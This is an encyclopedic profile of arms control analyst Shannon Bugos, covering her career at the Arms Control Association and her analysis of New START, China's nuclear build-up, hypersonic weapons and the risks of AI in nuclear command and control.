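# Shannon Bugos: Career and Writing at the Arms Control Association

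## Education and career in staff pages and profiles

Shannon Bugos is a nuclear policy analyst who worked at the Arms Control Association (ACA) in Washington from the summer of 2019 until January 2024, when she joined the US State Department. The ACA is a nongovernmental organisation that researches and advocates arms control. Bugos wrote there mainly about the nuclear forces of the United States, Russia and China, and about hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre while flying at at least five times the speed of sound. In 2023 she published a report on new military technologies, including artificial intelligence.

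Public information about Bugos's career comes mostly from staff pages, author notes, event programmes and the association's newsletters. Several of the author notes share whole sentences, which suggests that they come from one text that she or her employer supplied, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The notes are good evidence of what she studied and what her job involved, but they give few dates.

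### The association and its journal

The ACA dates its founding to 1971. At the Arms Control Association's *50th Anniversary Annual Meeting* (2022), the executive director, Daryl Kimball, recalled that its first newsletter, in April 1972, set out the aim of promoting public understanding of the need to limit and eliminate armaments. He put the total number of people who had ever worked there at 197. The organisation is small, and the staff list in the programme of its April 2019 annual meeting, the Arms Control Association's *New Risks and New Arms Control Solutions* (2019), has thirteen names, including three fellows.

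*Arms Control Today* (ACT) is the association's monthly journal. Staff members write news reports and analysis for it, and outside experts write the longer features. The editors also run interviews with officials and, according to the Arms Control Association (2023), a series of essays by younger writers. According to a standing notice (Arms Control Today, 2020), opinions in the journal belong to their authors and not to the association.

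That notice matters for anyone reading Bugos, because her employer also campaigned on the subjects she covered. The Arms Control Association's September newsletter, *Preventing a New Global Nuclear Arms Race* (2019), urged readers to write to Congress in favour of extending a treaty that the association's own staff were covering as news. An analyst at the ACA is both a reporter and an advocate. A news report in ACT, an opinion piece in an outside publication and an "issue brief" (a short policy paper that the association publishes) are different kinds of writing, even when the same person wrote all three in the same month.

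The Arms Control Association described her job on its staff page as research, analysis and media commentary. Her subjects were US-Russian nuclear arms control, disarmament and risk reduction, the US defence budget, China's arsenal, hypersonic weapons and emerging technologies, and she reported on them for ACT and the newsletter *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The Arms Control Association (2021) listed three media appearances within three weeks in autumn 2021. *The Washington Post* quoted her on a North Korean missile test, *Time* quoted her on a Chinese one, and she discussed hypersonic weapons on a podcast of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for work on nuclear risk.

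Terms from the field recur throughout Bugos's writing. One is strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states see no incentive to strike first or to build up their strategic forces. A government that fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early in a crisis and to build more of them in quieter years. A new weapon can therefore damage stability without being used, by giving a government more reason to fear such an attack.

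Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry nuclear orders. It directly affects stability because a false alarm could lead a government to launch in error, and a government that expected to lose its communications early in a war might decide to launch before that happened.

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) lists the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers. The treaty also let each country check on the other. Vice Admiral David Kriete, then deputy commander of the US military command responsible for nuclear forces,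 told reporters in July 2019 that without those checks the United States would have to look for other ways to fill the gaps in its knowledge. The treaty was due to lapse in February 2021 unless the two presidents agreed to extend it by up to five years. They extended it by the full five years, and it expired on 5 February 2026, a date the Arms Control Association (2025) had highlighted to its donors the summer before.

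### Notre Dame and the Truman organisations

Bugos earned a bachelor's degree in peace studies, English and business economics at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. The university's Kellogg Institute, a centre for international studies, has a page with two biographies of her, one current as of 2022 and the other as of 2016, when she was still part of the campus community. The older one is more useful because she wrote it in the first person and described her research at some length. The same page lists her majors as English and Spanish, which does not match the degree. The 2022 biography and the ACA staff page both list the degree's three subjects, so the English and Spanish listing is probably left over from an earlier stage of her studies. None of these sources includes her graduation year.

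As a student, Bugos worked for Professor Verdeja for about two years on a project called "Mass Murder, Inc." It examined whether and how the way a country organises its government, military and police changes the probability of genocide or mass atrocity. Bugos read reports on armed forces, summarised the relevant parts, and coded them, which means sorting the information into categories so that a researcher can compare many cases. *Shannon Bugos*, her author page at Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, adds that these were defence and security reports from IHS Jane's, a commercial publisher of military reference works. She coded how far a country's military had taken part in the killing. By 2016 she had moved to another of Verdeja's projects, on bystanders to conflict and how much responsibility they bear for letting the violence go on.

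In the summer of 2015, Bugos went to Ireland and Northern Ireland for her own research on the Field Day Theatre Company, which emerged during the Troubles, the conflict she dated from 1968 to 1998. The company's founders borrowed the idea of a "fifth province" from an earlier Irish publication. It was an imagined Ireland, alongside the four real provinces, where prejudice would fall away. They hoped that a shared cultural space might let Protestants and Catholics picture living together peacefully before politics made it possible. Bugos wanted to know how far the company had succeeded, and whether an imagined place outside a conflict can help people with incompatible world-views negotiate. She worked in archives and conducted more than a dozen interviews.

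Later profiles describe this only as research on the role of literature in Northern Irish peacebuilding in the 1990s, omitting the theatre company. The funding details also differ. In the 2016 student text, she credited grants from three Notre Dame institutes (Kellogg, Kroc and Nanovic), while her Just Security profile mentions two competitive grants. The difference is minor, but fairly typical of how precise such notes are.

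In her 2016 biography, Bugos named human rights, genocide, mass atrocity and women's rights as her interests and did not mention nuclear weapons. In these texts, she does not connect coding reports on armies to reporting on missile forces, or the fifth province to arms control talks between rivals. A reader could make those connections, but many peace studies students must have done similar work without ending up in nuclear policy.

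Her next recorded job was as communications and writing manager at the Truman Center for National Policy and the Truman National Security Project, two connected national security organisations. She helped members and senior staff with media outreach and with developing their messages. The profiles give no dates for this job, but it must fall between her student years and the summer of 2019. It gave her practice in explaining policy to journalists, which was a large part of her later work at the ACA.

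### From research assistant to the State Department

The ACA's publications narrow down when Bugos arrived. She is not on the staff list of 15 April 2019. That summer *Good News*, another of the association's newsletters, welcomed her and Julia Masterson as "two new research analysts" and said goodbye to Shervin Taheran, one of the two research assistants on the April list. By 7 August an issue brief had appeared under Bugos's and Kimball's names. "Research analyst" seems to have been a loose description of the two newcomers, because the August and September newsletters both list Bugos as a research assistant. None of her profiles explains how the association came to hire her.

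She started at a bad time for nuclear arms control. On 2 August 2019 the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement under which Washington and Moscow had eliminated 2,692 missiles. That left New START as the only nuclear arms control agreement between them, and John Bolton, then national security adviser, had already called its extension unlikely. Bugos reported on all of this in the August newsletter with Kingston Reif, the association's director for disarmament policy. Because the ACA has only a dozen or so staff, its research assistants also work outside the office. The September calendar listed Bugos as its representative at a United Nations conference in New York on the treaty banning nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force.

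It is less clear how long she kept that first title. Defense One, a news site on defence policy, lists her as a research assistant on an author page with three opinion pieces. She wrote one with Kimball and one with Reif. In the third, which she wrote alone, she argued that the new president, Joe Biden, should extend New START by the full five years. That argument only made sense between Biden's election in November 2020 and the extension early in 2021, so she was probably still a research assistant that winter, though the site may have left an old title on the page when it added the article.

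By the middle of 2021 she was a research associate. The Arms Control Association used that title when it announced an issue brief she had written with Reif on Biden's first nuclear weapons budget, and again in October. At the annual meeting in June 2022, she moderated a panel on new weapon technologies as senior policy analyst. No dated record lists her as a "policy analyst", which would be the natural step between the two posts. Her second promotion came within about eight months of late October 2021, and her rise to senior policy analyst took about three years in all.

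She remained a senior policy analyst for the rest of her time there. Kimball (2023), in *Inside the Arms Control Association, September 2023*, referred readers to her latest ACT report for background on the stalled effort to open US-Russian talks, and noted that she had joined a discussion of nuclear dynamics at the Carnegie Corporation of New York in August. Another 2023 newsletter, in which the Arms Control Association announced her report on emerging technologies, also lists her as senior policy analyst. Her last known public appearance for the association was on 13 November 2023, when she moderated an event at the National Press Club on the risks AI poses for decisions about nuclear weapons. In its account of the event, the Arms Control Association (2023) named her and Michael Klare, a senior fellow, as the leaders of its project on emerging military technologies.

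Kimball reported Bugos's departure in *Nuclear Arms Control Remains at Risk*, the association's newsletter for January 2024. Her colleagues had said goodbye "(for now)" on 10 January, and she had joined the State Department's Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence Affairs. The notice does not give her new job title. The office develops and negotiates nuclear arms control agreements, deals with Congress over them, and analyses whether the parties comply. It belonged to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, according to *Maggie Tennis*, the Scoville Fellowship's biography of another officer who worked there.

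Bugos followed other ACA staff into government. The office's director at the time, Wade Boese, had been on the ACA's policy staff from 1998 to 2009, and Reif had already left for the Pentagon, where he became a deputy assistant secretary of defense. The association counted Bugos as the sixth of its staff members, interns or peace fellows to join the State or Defense Department in five years. It thanked her for "invaluable" contributions on US-Russian arms control, the cost of modernising the US nuclear arsenal, hypersonic weapons, and the effects of disruptive technologies on strategic stability. The list of topics is reliable, but the praise is less so because it comes from an employer's farewell to a colleague, in a newsletter that also asks for donations.

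Three web pages still list Bugos in jobs she has left. The ACA staff page and a profile at Georgetown University's Berkley Center both describe her as senior policy analyst, though the Berkley Center lists her only as a past contributor to its work. Defense One still describes her as a research assistant. None of these pages is dated.

Her current position is also uncertain because the bureau she joined in 2024 no longer exists in its old form. In March 2026, DiNanno (2026) testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the State Department had merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. No public notice has come to light that places Bugos in the new bureau or elsewhere.

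## Reporting and analysis on Russia, China and hypersonic weapons

Bugos's news reports for ACT mostly relay what officials announced, with comments from a few outside experts on what it might mean. She stated her own positions elsewhere, in opinion pieces for Defense One, an October 2022 issue brief and a long report on hypersonic weapons. The subjects overlap, sometimes within a few months. In January 2021 she argued for extending New START, and two months later she shared the byline on ACT's news story about the extension.

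### Russia and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres until it ended in August 2019. Within months, Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute and Tim Morrison, a former National Security Council official, called for faster work on conventional missiles of this kind. They argued that Russia had already fielded a missile that broke the treaty, that China had never joined it, and that new American missiles would give Washington something to bargain with. Bugos and Reif replied in *Building Post-INF Missiles Would Be a Waste, or Worse* (Defense One, 2020).

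Bugos and Reif conceded that cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres could help the United States and its allies counter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. But missiles within the old treaty limit, fired from three sites in Japan, could already reach Chinese warships in much of the East China Sea. Bugos and Reif worried more about a ballistic missile the Pentagon was developing, with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres. From Guam it could hit Pyongyang in 20 minutes, and North Korean leaders who feared a strike on themselves might escalate to nuclear use sooner. They also doubted that any ally would host the missiles, and they saw no military need for them in Europe. In an article published by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, even a supporter of leaving the treaty thought aircraft and sea-launched missiles could do the job there.

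Bugos and Reif doubted that NATO would again agree to American missiles as a bargaining tool. Several NATO leaders had asked for them in the 1980s, but the Soviet threat was much greater then. Bugos and Reif proposed extending New START as a first step instead.

A year later, the question was how long to extend New START. Some of Biden's advisers reportedly wanted a short extension, to press Moscow for concessions in return for keeping the treaty alive. In *Biden Should Extend New START — and By the Full Five Years* (Defense One, 2021), Bugos called this an extremely poor bet, because Donald Trump's negotiators had just tried it and failed. They had first demanded a three-way agreement that included China, and then a freeze on all US and Russian warheads, which Russia dismissed as "unrealistic". The threat to let the treaty lapse works only if Russia needs the treaty more than the United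 States does, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had repeatedly denied that. He would have denied it in any case, so the failed negotiation is better evidence. Bugos added that a long extension would not block a better deal, since New START allowed the two countries to replace it early.

Her critics interpret the same negotiation differently. The Heritage Foundation's *Arms Control Policy Under Biden Not Off to a Good New START* argues that Putin stalled as the US election approached because he expected easier terms from the next president, and that Biden then gave him those terms. Christopher Ford, a State Department official under Trump, said in PBS's *U.S. and Russia agree to extend limits on nuclear arms* that Washington could have used a series of short extensions as a negotiating tool. This is a weakness in her argument, because if Moscow was waiting for Biden, Trump's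 failure is little evidence of how the same pressure would have worked for a president with four years ahead of him.

The two governments completed the five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, as Reif and Bugos reported in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* (2021). They did not agree on a successor in the extra years, but the extension kept the treaty in force beyond Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the month in which a one-year extension would have run out.

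Bugos published her own design for a successor that October, in the Arms Control Association's *Toward a New Nuclear Arms Control Framework Arrangement* (2022). She called the war indefensible and wanted formal negotiations with Moscow anyway, starting by the end of 2022, because a Russian arsenal without limits or inspections would make escalation and miscalculation more likely. She had given up on a treaty in the traditional form. The Senate would not approve one, so the two presidents might have to settle for an executive agreement, which does not need a Senate vote. Her main proposals were these:

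- Each side would cut its deployed strategic warheads from 1,550 to 1,000, and the limits would also cover new delivery systems such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.
- The two countries would ban or restrict at least some of the missiles that the INF Treaty had prohibited, for example by keeping nuclear-armed ones out of Europe.
- They would exchange detailed declarations of their tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield. Russia had an estimated 1,900 and the United States about 100 in Europe, and no agreement had ever covered them.
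- They would cap missile defence interceptors, perhaps at 100 each, the number in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that Washington left in 2002.
- Inspections would continue as under New START, with visits to missile defence sites added.

The figure of 1,000 rests on a 2013 Obama administration finding that the United States could safely go up to a third below the New START level of 1,550. That would leave about 1,033, so Bugos was asking for a slightly deeper cut than the finding supported. The finding also predated Russia's new delivery systems and most of China's build-up. Bugos acknowledged those changes and answered that American weapons had improved as well.

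The cap on interceptors was probably the hardest part for Washington to accept. She argued that the United States would give up little by limiting defences against long-range missiles, because they perform unreliably even in scripted tests. Russia might still make concessions in return, most likely because its planners worry about what American defences could become.

She also proposed that both countries at least pledge to keep to the old limits if they had no new agreement by February 2026.

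Her deadline passed without negotiations. In *Russia Suspends New START* (2023), Bugos reported Putin's announcement on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. In a talk to a physics society that April, she still offered a "potential course" to a new arrangement.

On 2 June Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia talks without preconditions in a speech at the ACA's annual meeting. Bugos's employer had hosted the speech and broadly wanted what he proposed, but her two stories on it are restrained. *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (2023) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, who called the speech "important and positive", but also reports Putin's continued dismissal of talks. *Russia Still Awaiting Formal U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (2023), in the September issue, reports a Russian deputy foreign minister's statement that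 nothing had arrived in writing and an American spokesperson's statement that Washington had conveyed the proposal "privately", without choosing between them. More importantly for the arms race, it also reports the State Department's judgment that, as of 1 July, Russia had not significantly exceeded New START's central limits, although inspections and routine notifications had stopped.

Bugos was more pessimistic when speaking for herself. "I don't see many bright spots," she said in *Nuclear Times* (2023), a discussion with two academics published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. She thought that Washington and Moscow still had broadly the same agendas, but that the circumstances were "vastly different" and that proposals for US-Russian arms control now had to take China into account.

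Russia rejected the offer in a written reply on 2 December 2023, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2024), in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. In September 2025 Putin proposed something close to Bugos's fallback, saying that Russia was prepared to observe the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired. WiredGov's *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts* urged the Trump administration to weigh this offer against its own priorities. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Bugos had warned in a 2023 newsletter item for the Arms Control Association that both countries could double their arsenals once that happened. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, still wants a treaty but does not share Bugos's emphasis on lower numbers, and would build the next one around inspections and information sharing instead of numerical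 limits.

### China's growing arsenal

Bugos wrote mainly news about China. In *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, Bugos and Masterson (2021) reported that analysts had used satellite images to identify at least 250 new missile silos under construction. The analysts had counted 119 near Yumen, 110 near Hami and at least 29 at a possible third site in Inner Mongolia. Before then, China had about 20 silos for its liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles.

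Vipin Narang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out, however, that China might not fill every silo and could instead move a smaller number of missiles among them, so that an attacker would not know which silos to hit. Estimates of China's existing stockpile differed widely. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put it at 350 warheads in 2021, while the Pentagon's 2020 report put it in the low 200s.

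In November 2021, Bugos reported on a Chinese weapon test in *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021). US intelligence sources had told the *Financial Times* that on 27 July 2021 China sent a nuclear-capable glide vehicle around the world on a rocket, and that it landed within two dozen miles of its target. Bugos explained that a weapon that travels part of the way in orbit can approach the United States over Antarctica, while American early-warning radars are concentrated in the Arctic. The Soviet Union had deployed a similar system in the 1970s. She also reported the Chinese foreign ministry's statement that it had been a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. Her follow-up, *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile* (Bugos, 2022), still said that China had "allegedly" carried out the test, which the Pentagon later confirmed.

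In *Pentagon Sees Faster Chinese Nuclear Expansion*, Bugos (2021) reported a new Pentagon forecast of 700 Chinese nuclear warheads by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030, more than double the previous year's forecast. Just over a year later, in *Pentagon: Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Exceeds 400 Warheads*, Bugos and Klare (2023) reported a further projection of about 1,500 by 2035. They explained that the Pentagon had extended its earlier estimate on the assumption that China kept up its pace.

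In her 2022 brief, Bugos was sceptical of such forecasts and noted that the Pentagon's past projections had varied enormously. So far, the growth of China's arsenal has tended to support the Pentagon's forecasts. China probably had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024, according to Kuramitsu (2025) in *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*. In a newer report, the Pentagon found that production was slower in 2024 but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon*.

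Her advice did not depend much on the exact number of Chinese warheads. Even with 1,000, China would have far fewer than the roughly 4,000 she gave for the United States and 4,500 for Russia, so it would never accept equal limits. She therefore wanted a separate US-Chinese dialogue that began with modest tasks, such as getting to know each other's officials and agreeing on a glossary. Meanwhile, she wanted Washington and Moscow to go ahead without waiting for Beijing.

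She also thought Americans underrated their own part in the build-up. In the discussion for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, she said she was "jolted" to see US intelligence agencies attribute China's expansion to American missile defences in their 2023 threat assessment. In her December 2021 news story, Tong Zhao, a Beijing-based expert, had accepted that explanation as technically correct but thought it missed China's larger aim, which was to make Washington accept that neither country could threaten nuclear war without risking its own destruction. If Zhao is right, limits on interceptors would help less than Bugos hoped.

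### Hypersonic weapons

Bugos and Reif (2021) explained in *Understanding Hypersonic Weapons* that the new feature of these weapons is sustained manoeuvring flight inside the atmosphere. Their speed is not new, since Minuteman III, the American intercontinental ballistic missile, reaches 23 times the speed of sound. A rocket launches a hypersonic glide vehicle, which glides to its target without an engine at altitudes between 40 and 100 kilometres. A hypersonic cruise missile flies lower, at 20 to 30 kilometres, and is powered in flight by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it at very high speed.

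A ballistic missile follows a high and largely predictable arc, so radar can detect it early and a defender can estimate where it will land. A glider stays low, which delays detection, and it can change course for most of its flight. American defences against long-range missiles mostly try to hit them in space, where a glider spends little time.

Supporters of hypersonic weapons made a serious case for them. Michael White, who ran the Pentagon's hypersonic programmes, said that existing cruise missiles would take about ten times as long as US rivals' fast weapons to carry out long-range strikes. Proponents also hoped to destroy mobile missile launchers before they could move or fire. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons* added that the weapons' low signatures make them harder to find and intercept, and quoted Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, who refused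 to concede the advantage to adversaries. Dean Wilkening, a physicist whom Bugos and Reif cited at length on the dangers, still wanted enough hypersonic weapons to deter Chinese attacks on American carriers and airfields, and estimated the number of targets at many hundreds or even several thousand.

Bugos and Reif doubted that the weapons would deliver all this. Air resistance slows a glider so much that over long distances its average speed falls below that of a ballistic missile, and it may be slow enough near the target for short-range defences to hit it. Extreme heat can erode its surface and block its communications. An attacker must also locate a mobile launcher before hitting it, and a faster missile does not help with that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) went further and found few meaningful advantages over existing missiles in speed,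 accuracy or the ability to evade defences. Bugos and Reif treated the weapons' performance as an open question and complained that the Pentagon was spending as if it were settled.

The Biden administration asked for $3.8 billion for hypersonic work in fiscal year 2022. Congress's auditors put the total for 2015 to 2024 at $15 billion, not counting the cost of producing or maintaining operational weapons. The cost of one Air Force missile had risen by nearly 40 per cent within a year. General Timothy Ray of the Air Force criticised the Army's ground-launched weapon, calling it "a stupid idea" to pay for something his service could already do.

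The part of the report closest to Bugos's other work is about how these weapons could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. If the United States fired a conventional glider at a Chinese base that houses both conventional and nuclear missiles, Chinese commanders might conclude that Washington was trying to destroy their nuclear forces. It may also be unclear whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, especially when a country fields both versions of the same missile, as Russia and China do. In 2007, Congress blocked a plan to put conventional warheads on some submarine-launched Trident missiles for fear that Russia would mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

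Short flight times make both mistakes more likely. Bugos and Reif cited a Rand Corporation estimate that a missile travelling at ten times the speed of sound would cover 1,000 kilometres in about six minutes. They also quoted Klare's figure of five minutes for a glider to travel 2,000 miles, which cannot be right because it implies a speed of 24,000 miles an hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit. At the speed in the Rand estimate, the trip would take nearly 20 minutes. They noted that a hypersonic weapon saves little time over intercontinental distances compared with a ballistic missile, so the danger is mostly regional. Bugos later felt some of that pressure in a virtual-reality simulation that put her in the president's place during a nuclear crisis. She told the Carnegie discussion that she had "never been so discombobulated and overwhelmed in my life".

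The report describes the same weapons as both overrated and dangerous. These claims are mostly compatible because the danger depends partly on perception. If Chinese leaders believe that American gliders can find and destroy their mobile missiles, they have a reason to build more missiles or fire them early, whether or not the belief is true.

Bugos and Reif largely collected other people's ideas for possible remedies. Pranay Vaddi and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had suggested counting intercontinental gliders under the limits of a treaty to follow New START. Heather Williams of King's College London had proposed a ceiling of 1,000 warheads on 600 delivery vehicles, including gliders, so a country that wanted more gliders would have to give up other nuclear forces. A test ban also had supporters, but Acton objected that no clear line separates gliders from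 ballistic missiles whose warheads steer on the way down, and China would not give those up.

The six recommendations to Congress were milder than the criticism that preceded them. Bugos and Reif asked for hearings, an independent technical assessment, a cost estimate that included alternatives, an intelligence assessment of how rivals would react, and talks with the State Department about arms control. The only recommendation that would have withheld money was to put conditions on funding for the Army's weapon until the Pentagon explained its purpose and where it would go. Elsewhere, the report lists cancelling the weapon as one option.

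*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) later argued that arms control analysis in this debate "risks developing solutions for the wrong problems" and could even reduce stability. This general objection applies less to Bugos and Reif than to most, since they wanted the Pentagon to establish what the weapons were for before Congress paid for large numbers of them. By November 2023, however, Russia, China and the United States were all fielding glide weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Hypersonic Weapons Fact Sheet* (2023), while engine problems and doubtful accuracy kept most of the cruise missiles in development.

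## How AI entered her work and the risks her 2023 report describes

AI became part of Bugos's work in March 2021, when the ACA began a project on new military technologies that could help turn a conventional conflict into a nuclear war. The project covered AI, hypersonic weapons, cyberattacks on nuclear systems, anti-satellite weapons, drones and lethal autonomous weapons. It ended in December 2022, and Bugos (2023) published its results the following May in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, her only long piece of writing on AI. Michael Klare did most of the association's other work on the subject and had started before she arrived.

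### Klare's part and hers

Klare taught peace and security studies at a group of Massachusetts colleges until 2018. That December, *Arms Control Today* published the first of six articles that he later turned into a report, *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023). In the preface, he recalls asking Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan in September 2019 whether he had doubts about AI in nuclear command systems. Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the military, but he said this was the one area where he paused.

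In 2020 Klare organised a consultation with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the White House. The Arms Control Association used it to argue that humans should keep control of every decision involving nuclear weapons, and that command systems should have "tripwires" to block automated escalation without human approval. The association says the commission adopted both ideas and that the commission's report then influenced the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy, in which it promises to keep a human "in the loop". The association was describing its own influence in a newsletter to supporters, so the claimed effect on Pentagon policy needs better evidence. The newsletter credits Klare with the consultation, and its item on AI mentions Bugos only as the moderator of an upcoming panel.

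In June 2022, 15 months into the project, Bugos told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting that AI was a field she had "only recently started to learn about". She was moderating a panel on new weapon technologies with Klare, space security specialist Victoria Samson and Lindsay Rand, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland. Bugos had first asked Rand to talk about military AI in general, but Rand persuaded her that "advanced computing technologies" was a better term because progress in AI also depends on hardware. Bugos asked the panellists to define their terms, then describe the risks, then suggest remedies, and her report follows the same order.

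Klare's report came out in February 2023, three months before hers. He thanked Bugos for guidance on recent developments and for improving the final text, and she compiled the glossary and the tables of hypersonic weapons. Both also contributed that month to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), a press release on a new American declaration. Bugos explained the diplomatic background, and Klare argued that states could endorse the declaration and then violate it with impunity.

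Bugos does not appear to have written an AI-specific news story for ACT. In 2023, Klare (2023) wrote *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* for the April issue and *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI* for December, and Klare and Rostampour (2023) wrote *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI* for June. Klare was still reporting on military AI for the journal in late 2025.

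On 2 June 2023 Bugos moderated a panel on the risks and regulation of AI in nuclear command and control. The programme, the Arms Control Association's *Reducing Nuclear Threats in a Time of Peril* (2023), lists three speakers: Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Chris Meserole, who studied AI and security at the Brookings Institution; and Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, which Bugos joined seven months later. In November 2023 she and Jane Kinninmont of the European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, moderated an event on AI and nuclear decisions, where the network's researcher Alice Saltini presented the findings. As a moderator Bugos put questions to the speakers, so neither event is evidence of what she thought about regulation.

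### Five workshops

The European Leadership Network also supported the ACA's project, as part of a larger one funded by the German Federal Foreign Office. The association held five online workshops, each with 12 to 20 former officials, diplomats, and policy and technical experts. One workshop covered only AI, and another covered both drones and autonomous weapons. In the first half of each workshop, participants defined a technology and discussed its risks to strategic stability. In the second half, they looked for ways to reduce those risks and also talked in small groups.

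The project's leaders then chose the risks that participants had raised repeatedly and "with great concern", and sorted them into four themes. This is a reasonable way to collect expert judgement, but Bugos doesn't say how many people named each risk, estimate how likely any of the risks are, or test an AI system.

Bugos's views are also hard to separate from those of the workshop participants. The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a sentence reflects a consensus, one forceful participant's opinion or Bugos's own view. She accepts responsibility for the content, so the report is fair evidence of what she was willing to publish under her name.

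The footnotes add less independent support than they might seem to. Bugos cites articles by Klare and Rand for two of her main points about AI, and she had told the 2022 meeting that her panellists had taken part in some of the workshops. When the discussions and the published literature agree, some of the same people may have contributed to both.

### What counts as AI

Bugos uses AI as an umbrella term for many computing techniques that let machines solve problems that once required human thought. She stresses that AI is not a single technology that an inspector could identify. "AI-enabled capabilities" are the military uses of AI, including early warning, intelligence gathering, surveillance, and selecting or striking targets.

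Bugos takes her definitions of automation and autonomy from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An automated system, such as a robotic arm in a factory, follows a fixed procedure and cannot handle uncertainty in its surroundings. Autonomy is a more complex form of automation, in which a machine performs a task under explicit or implicit rules without human intervention. Elsewhere she calls autonomy a by-product of AI, which does not quite fit this definition, since a machine could follow explicit rules without AI.

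A lethal autonomous weapons system selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Bugos, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that a person switches the weapon on, and it then strikes whenever its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

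Her distinction between these weapons and drones is blurry because her definition of a drone includes vehicles that are "usually autonomous". Klare distinguished them more clearly on the 2022 panel, saying that a human operator watches through a drone's camera and decides whether to attack, while an autonomous weapon can make that choice alone. Bugos also mentions experts who would rather avoid technical definitions and ask which critical functions a machine performs without a person. That question is probably more useful for assessing nuclear risk, since software that doesn't fire weapons can still influence a decision to launch them.

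### Four ways to a nuclear crisis

The four risks are faster conflict, more uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing. Bugos presents them separately, but her discussion links the first three, which can form a single chain of events.

Suppose Russia and NATO are already fighting in Europe, the setting Bugos singles out for short- and medium-range hypersonic weapons. Russia fires one at a NATO command post 1,000 kilometres away. It could arrive in about six minutes, according to the estimate in her 2021 report with Reif. Satellites, radars and AI-enabled intelligence systems start delivering data. Officers need to know whether the warhead is nuclear, whether the target is the command post or the nuclear forces nearby, and whether more missiles are coming, but they have more information than they can check in that time.

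They may then hand the sorting to an AI system. At first it only filters the data, but it could also interpret the attack, compare possible responses and recommend one. The American president would still make the decision, but would know only what the system had selected and have almost no time to question it. An error early in the analysis could reach the president, and the pressure would favour the worst interpretation.

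Each step is plausible, though a government could stop the chain at several points. Bugos notes that the pressure to act within six minutes is greatest when leaders believe they are about to lose the nuclear forces they would use to retaliate. One missile aimed at a command post in Europe would not threaten American submarines at sea, so a president could wait for it to land. A larger attack that also seemed to threaten missile silos would be more dangerous.

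AI could also add to uncertainty well before any launch. Bugos warns that systems that sift huge amounts of surveillance data may produce false alarms. Even if they work well, they may weaken strategic stability by helping to find mobile missiles and submarines, which survive a first strike by staying hidden.

Rand had urged caution about this at the 2022 meeting. She agreed that faster data processing could in theory help to track such forces, but said that deploying enough sensors was a separate, practical problem. She also feared that exaggerated warnings could be used to argue for more nuclear weapons. Bugos asked whether the panel itself was guilty of hype, and Rand replied that she always tried to be careful about caveats. In the report, Bugos writes that AI "could" make these forces easier to find, but she does not explain how difficult that would be.

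Bugos quotes Rand, who was more worried about arms racing. No country can verify how good another's military AI is, so governments must act on impressions. A state that boasts about its AI, or keeps quiet about it, may lead a rival to build more than it needs. The argument is persuasive, but the report's concrete examples of arms racing involve hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons rather than AI.

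One danger Bugos describes in the report is a "flash war", a term she takes from Klare. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, Klare (2020) compared it to a "flash crash", in which competing trading algorithms set off a sudden fall on Wall Street. In a flash war, one country's warning system mistakes a rival's movements for preparation for an attack and orders the country's forces to get ready. The rival's system detects this and does the same, and the two systems escalate towards nuclear war faster than people can intervene.

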